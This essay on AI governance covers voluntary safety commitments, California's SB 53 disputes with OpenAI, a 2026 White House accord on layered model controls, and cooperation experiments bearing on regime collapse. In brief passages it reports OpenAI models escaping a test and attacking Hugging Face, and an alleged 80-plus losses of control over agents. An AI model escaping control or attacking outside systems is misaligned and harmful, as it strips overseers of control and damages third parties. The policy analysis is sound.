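Suppose an outsider has a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous system this year, and the system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the world has no comparable system for defence. The risk is then 5 per cent. If five lawful laboratories keep developing and their systems cut that 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the risk from the outsider falls to 1 per cent. But the laboratories could also cause a catastrophe themselves. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the total risk is almost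 6 per cent, which is higher than if they had stopped. If each has a 0.2 per cent chance, the total is about 2 per cent, well below the original 5 per cent. Christiano, who is more hopeful, and MIRI, which is more fearful, disagree mainly about which of these figures is closer to the truth.

Even many safe and capable systems may not protect a target that is very hard to defend. An AI could design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to make it and nurses would have to give it to people. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, it reaches about 100 million after 100 days, the time in which an international vaccine coalition hopes to have a new vaccine ready. Starting the response 30 days earlier would reduce that number to about 1.6 million. Better disease monitoring might therefore save more lives than a better model, at least until factories and clinics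 can keep up.

Under a strict halt, lawful systems cannot stay ahead of an outsider who keeps developing AI. MIRI's draft agreement would let defenders use existing models but not train new ones to match a violator's. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project might be one condition for lifting the restrictions, alongside a record of success in making AI safe. Until then, their coalition would have to stop every outside project before it got far beyond the models everyone else was allowed to use.

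## Whether AI companies keep their commitments, and whether one breach leads to others

An AI system built outside a regulatory regime can make the regime collapse without causing a disaster, if the companies and states that have been obeying the rules see it and stop complying. How likely they are to stop depends partly on how committed they already are to the rules. Frontier developers have made many public promises about safety since 2023, and some have already become inconvenient to keep.

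### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release, protect unreleased weights and label AI-generated content. Nine more had joined a year later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score each of the 16 companies on what it had disclosed. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

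A company that scored zero may still have good security, because the scores measure disclosure and it may not want to reveal its defenses to attackers. But outsiders could not tell secrecy from neglect, since the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. A 2024 review by *MIT Technology Review* found the most progress on red-teaming (testing systems by attacking them) and on watermarks for AI-generated content, both of which companies already had commercial reasons to pursue.

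At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company was to state which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. About 12 of the 20 had published something by early 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had stated what level of capability would make it pause development, though this was close to the main point of the Seoul promise.

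### Broken promises and vague ones

A company can break a promise only if the promise is precise enough to break. The table compares five.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the computing power it then had for research on controlling superintelligence | The amount, if OpenAI disclosed it | Insiders told *Fortune* the team never got it; OpenAI disbanded the team within a year |
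| xAI, February 2025: a final safety framework within three months | The date | It came about three months late |
| Seoul signatories, 2024: a published framework by February 2025 | Whether the document existed | About 12 of 20 published one |
| Google, 2023: a public report on each significant new model | Whether a report came with the release | The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks after people could use the model |
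| White House signatories, 2023: priority for research on risks to society | Almost nothing | Nobody can say |

xAI clearly missed its deadline. Google's case is less clear. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google had called the early release experimental and said it was keeping its promises. The last promise in the table is so vague that a company could claim to have kept it after funding a single study. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends commitments that the public can verify.

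The public cannot verify whether companies keep some commitments, because the terms are secret. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House planned to keep secret its framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Only the companies that chose to take part would know what they had agreed to.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, gives some voluntary promises legal force in California. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own framework, so the state enforces whatever the company chose to promise. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by making exact promises than by making vague ones. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

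The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026, over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework required protection against a model escaping human control once the model was highly capable at hacking. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but had not added the protection. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant for models that could also work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law.

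The group's next accusation depends less on wording. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI said in a new framework published in May that it would give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and it may have assigned tiers without publishing them.

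No court has ruled on either accusation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Its rival Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

In the most serious incident of the year, OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face. This did not breach SB 53, California's AI safety law, because the law did not cover it. SB 53 mostly requires developers to report a loss of control only if somebody dies or gets hurt. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, explains that Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

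California tried another approach in November by suing OpenAI, as the attorney general's office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control but failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. If the state wins, a company that misleads the public about its safeguards could face penalties even where no AI law applies.

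### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
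- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump's voluntary AI safety accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump names the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive customers.

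The text originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Outsiders will be able to check whether companies have kept some of these promises, such as hiring an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the company sets the standards.

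Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can still decide how much oversight they get. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered.

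Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft made further promises in December, signing ten principles for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

Whether one violator makes others give up depends on how people respond when someone else does not do their share. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) tested this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put some or all of them into a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If one kept everything and the other three gave everything, that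 student ended up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Then each filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table counted for one randomly chosen student in each group, so everyone had a reason to fill it in honestly. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. Most of the rest increased their contributions as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and then reduced them.

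Cooperation can collapse in such a group even if most members are willing to do their share. Suppose three of four students each give 20 tokens in the first round and then match the average of what the other group members gave in the previous round, while the fourth never gives anything. The three each give 13.3 tokens in the next round, then 8.9, 5.9 and 4. In a group of ten with one free-rider, the decline is slower, and the other nine still give 12.5 tokens each after four rounds. If the cooperators matched the lowest contribution instead of the average, they would stop giving in the second round, whatever the group's size. The real conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the average, which would speed up the decline.

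In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had students play a similar game for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, students saw what each member of their group had given and could then pay to reduce particular members' earnings. Contributions fell steadily in the rounds without punishment, and many students gave nothing by the last one. Contributions rose almost at once when punishment was allowed, and in groups that stayed together, more than 80 per cent of students gave everything in the last round with punishment.

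Without punishment, a student who resented a free-rider could respond only by giving less, which also hurt the other cooperators. Punishment let students penalize the free-rider alone. A regulatory regime for AI also needs a way to penalize only the violator. If members can respond only by resuming development, one breach gives everyone a reason to leave. Cutting off the violator's chips or customers would let them respond without abandoning the regime.

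Companies and states differ from these students in important ways. The students learned exactly what each member had given, whereas AI developers mostly cannot see each other's safeguards, so a mistaken suspicion could start the decline. The stakes were also small, and nobody could win for good by defecting. Nor could students retaliate against a particular punisher, as a great power could if it faced sanctions. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), students who could punish their punishers became less willing to punish, and cooperation suffered.

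Executives may not be more selfish than students. Fehr and List (2004) compared students in Costa Rica with chief executives from the coffee industry in a trust game, and found the executives both more trusting and more trustworthy. But the executives were playing for themselves, with no shareholders to answer to.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers have made parts of their safety policies conditional on what other developers do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its February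 2025 framework that it might adopt the framework's measures only if others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic had a similar clause in its policy of October 2024. The company reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. That is plausible for misuse, since a criminal who can already get a dangerous model gains little from a second one. The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose nine careful laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6 per cent. If the nine become as reckless as the tenth, it rises to 40 per cent.

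In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such a promise made little sense for one company if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the clearest case so far of a developer weakening a commitment because of what others were doing, but it is ambiguous evidence of contagion, because a company that simply wanted to move faster could give the same reason. A company that dropped the promise only because of its rivals would restore it once they made a similar one.

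Naval powers tried a competitor clause in 1936. The United States, Britain and France agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but Japan refused to join. The treaty therefore allowed 16-inch guns if Japan had not accepted the limit by April 1937. In 1938, when Japan would not say what it was building, the members raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. Japan was in fact building ships of more than 60,000 tons. The clause let members respond to an outsider without abandoning all limits, but it did not restrain Japan. The Second World War soon ended the arrangement.

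### The case for deregulating because a rival is ahead

Countries often argue for dropping safety rules before any rival has broken one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must remove safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. This was closer to expecting a rival to defect and deciding to go first than to responding to a breach, because China had not broken any agreement by making progress.

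Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three false assumptions. The first is that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation. He thinks clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. He expects it to spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries racing to deploy systems they cannot control.

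Abiri's first point is a strong argument against permanently sacrificing safety for a few months' advantage. But if rivals catch up that quickly, a country that holds back alone will also lose its lead quickly. The strength of his second point depends on the kind of rule. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, which made firms change how they manufactured their products but let them keep selling them. A rival six months behind would need ten years to draw level if safety tests slowed the country's developers by 5 per cent, but only six months if the country stopped altogether. Abiri's argument therefore supports testing, reporting and liability rules much better than it supports a halt.

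### Rules that outlived a defector

Most states remained without nuclear weapons after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, no other country followed, and Nicaragua and Syria joined that year. Staying in the agreement required little, though, because each country sets its own target.

Something similar happened with AI in July 2025, when Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed anyway. The code makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, whether or not Meta signs.

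In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed why it is hard to predict whether a defection will spread. In a group of ten companies, one might break the rules whatever the others do, a second once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on. All ten would end up breaking the rules. But if the second company waited until two others had broken the rules, only the first would break them, even though no other company had changed. A regulator could therefore prevent many breaches by persuading the company most likely to follow a violator that compliance is still worthwhile. But companies have good reason to hide how close they are to breaking the rules.

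These cases offer only limited reassurance about a race for decisive power. The states that stayed in the Paris agreement did not expect the American withdrawal to give the United States power over them. A developer or state that expected an outside system to give its owner such power would have a much stronger reason to abandon restraint too. In an assurance problem, fear of falling behind is enough to end restraint, even if everyone would have preferred to continue it.

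### When rules cover only part of the industry

Incomplete rules can do harm even if everybody obeys them. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model two companies that share the revenue from an AI product. One creates a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can spend money on safety, and customers pay more for a safer product.

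In a simple version, each company's payoff is the product's final level of safety minus the square of the safety that company adds. Without rules, each adds 0.5, because adding more would lower its own payoff. The model's creator moves first, and the regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the model, the finished product or both.

| Rule | Added by the creator | Added by the adapter | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
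|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of 0.9 for the adapter's finished product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Minimums of 0.6 for the creator's model and 1.2 for the finished product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second case, the creator knows that the law will force the adapter to reach 0.9, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves all the safety work to the adapter. The product ends up less safe than it was without a rule. In the third case, each company adds 0.1 more than it would have chosen alone. This raises each company's costs by 0.11, but the product becomes 0.2 safer in total, which raises each company's income by 0.2, so both earn more. Laufer and his co-authors describe such a rule as a way for the companies to commit to something they both want but could not otherwise rely on.

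The result depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. If they are not, higher minimums only add to the companies' costs. The model also assumes that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply, so it does not describe what happens when one company refuses. The result is still an argument against regulating only the uses of AI, which many governments find easier than regulating the developers of general-purpose models.
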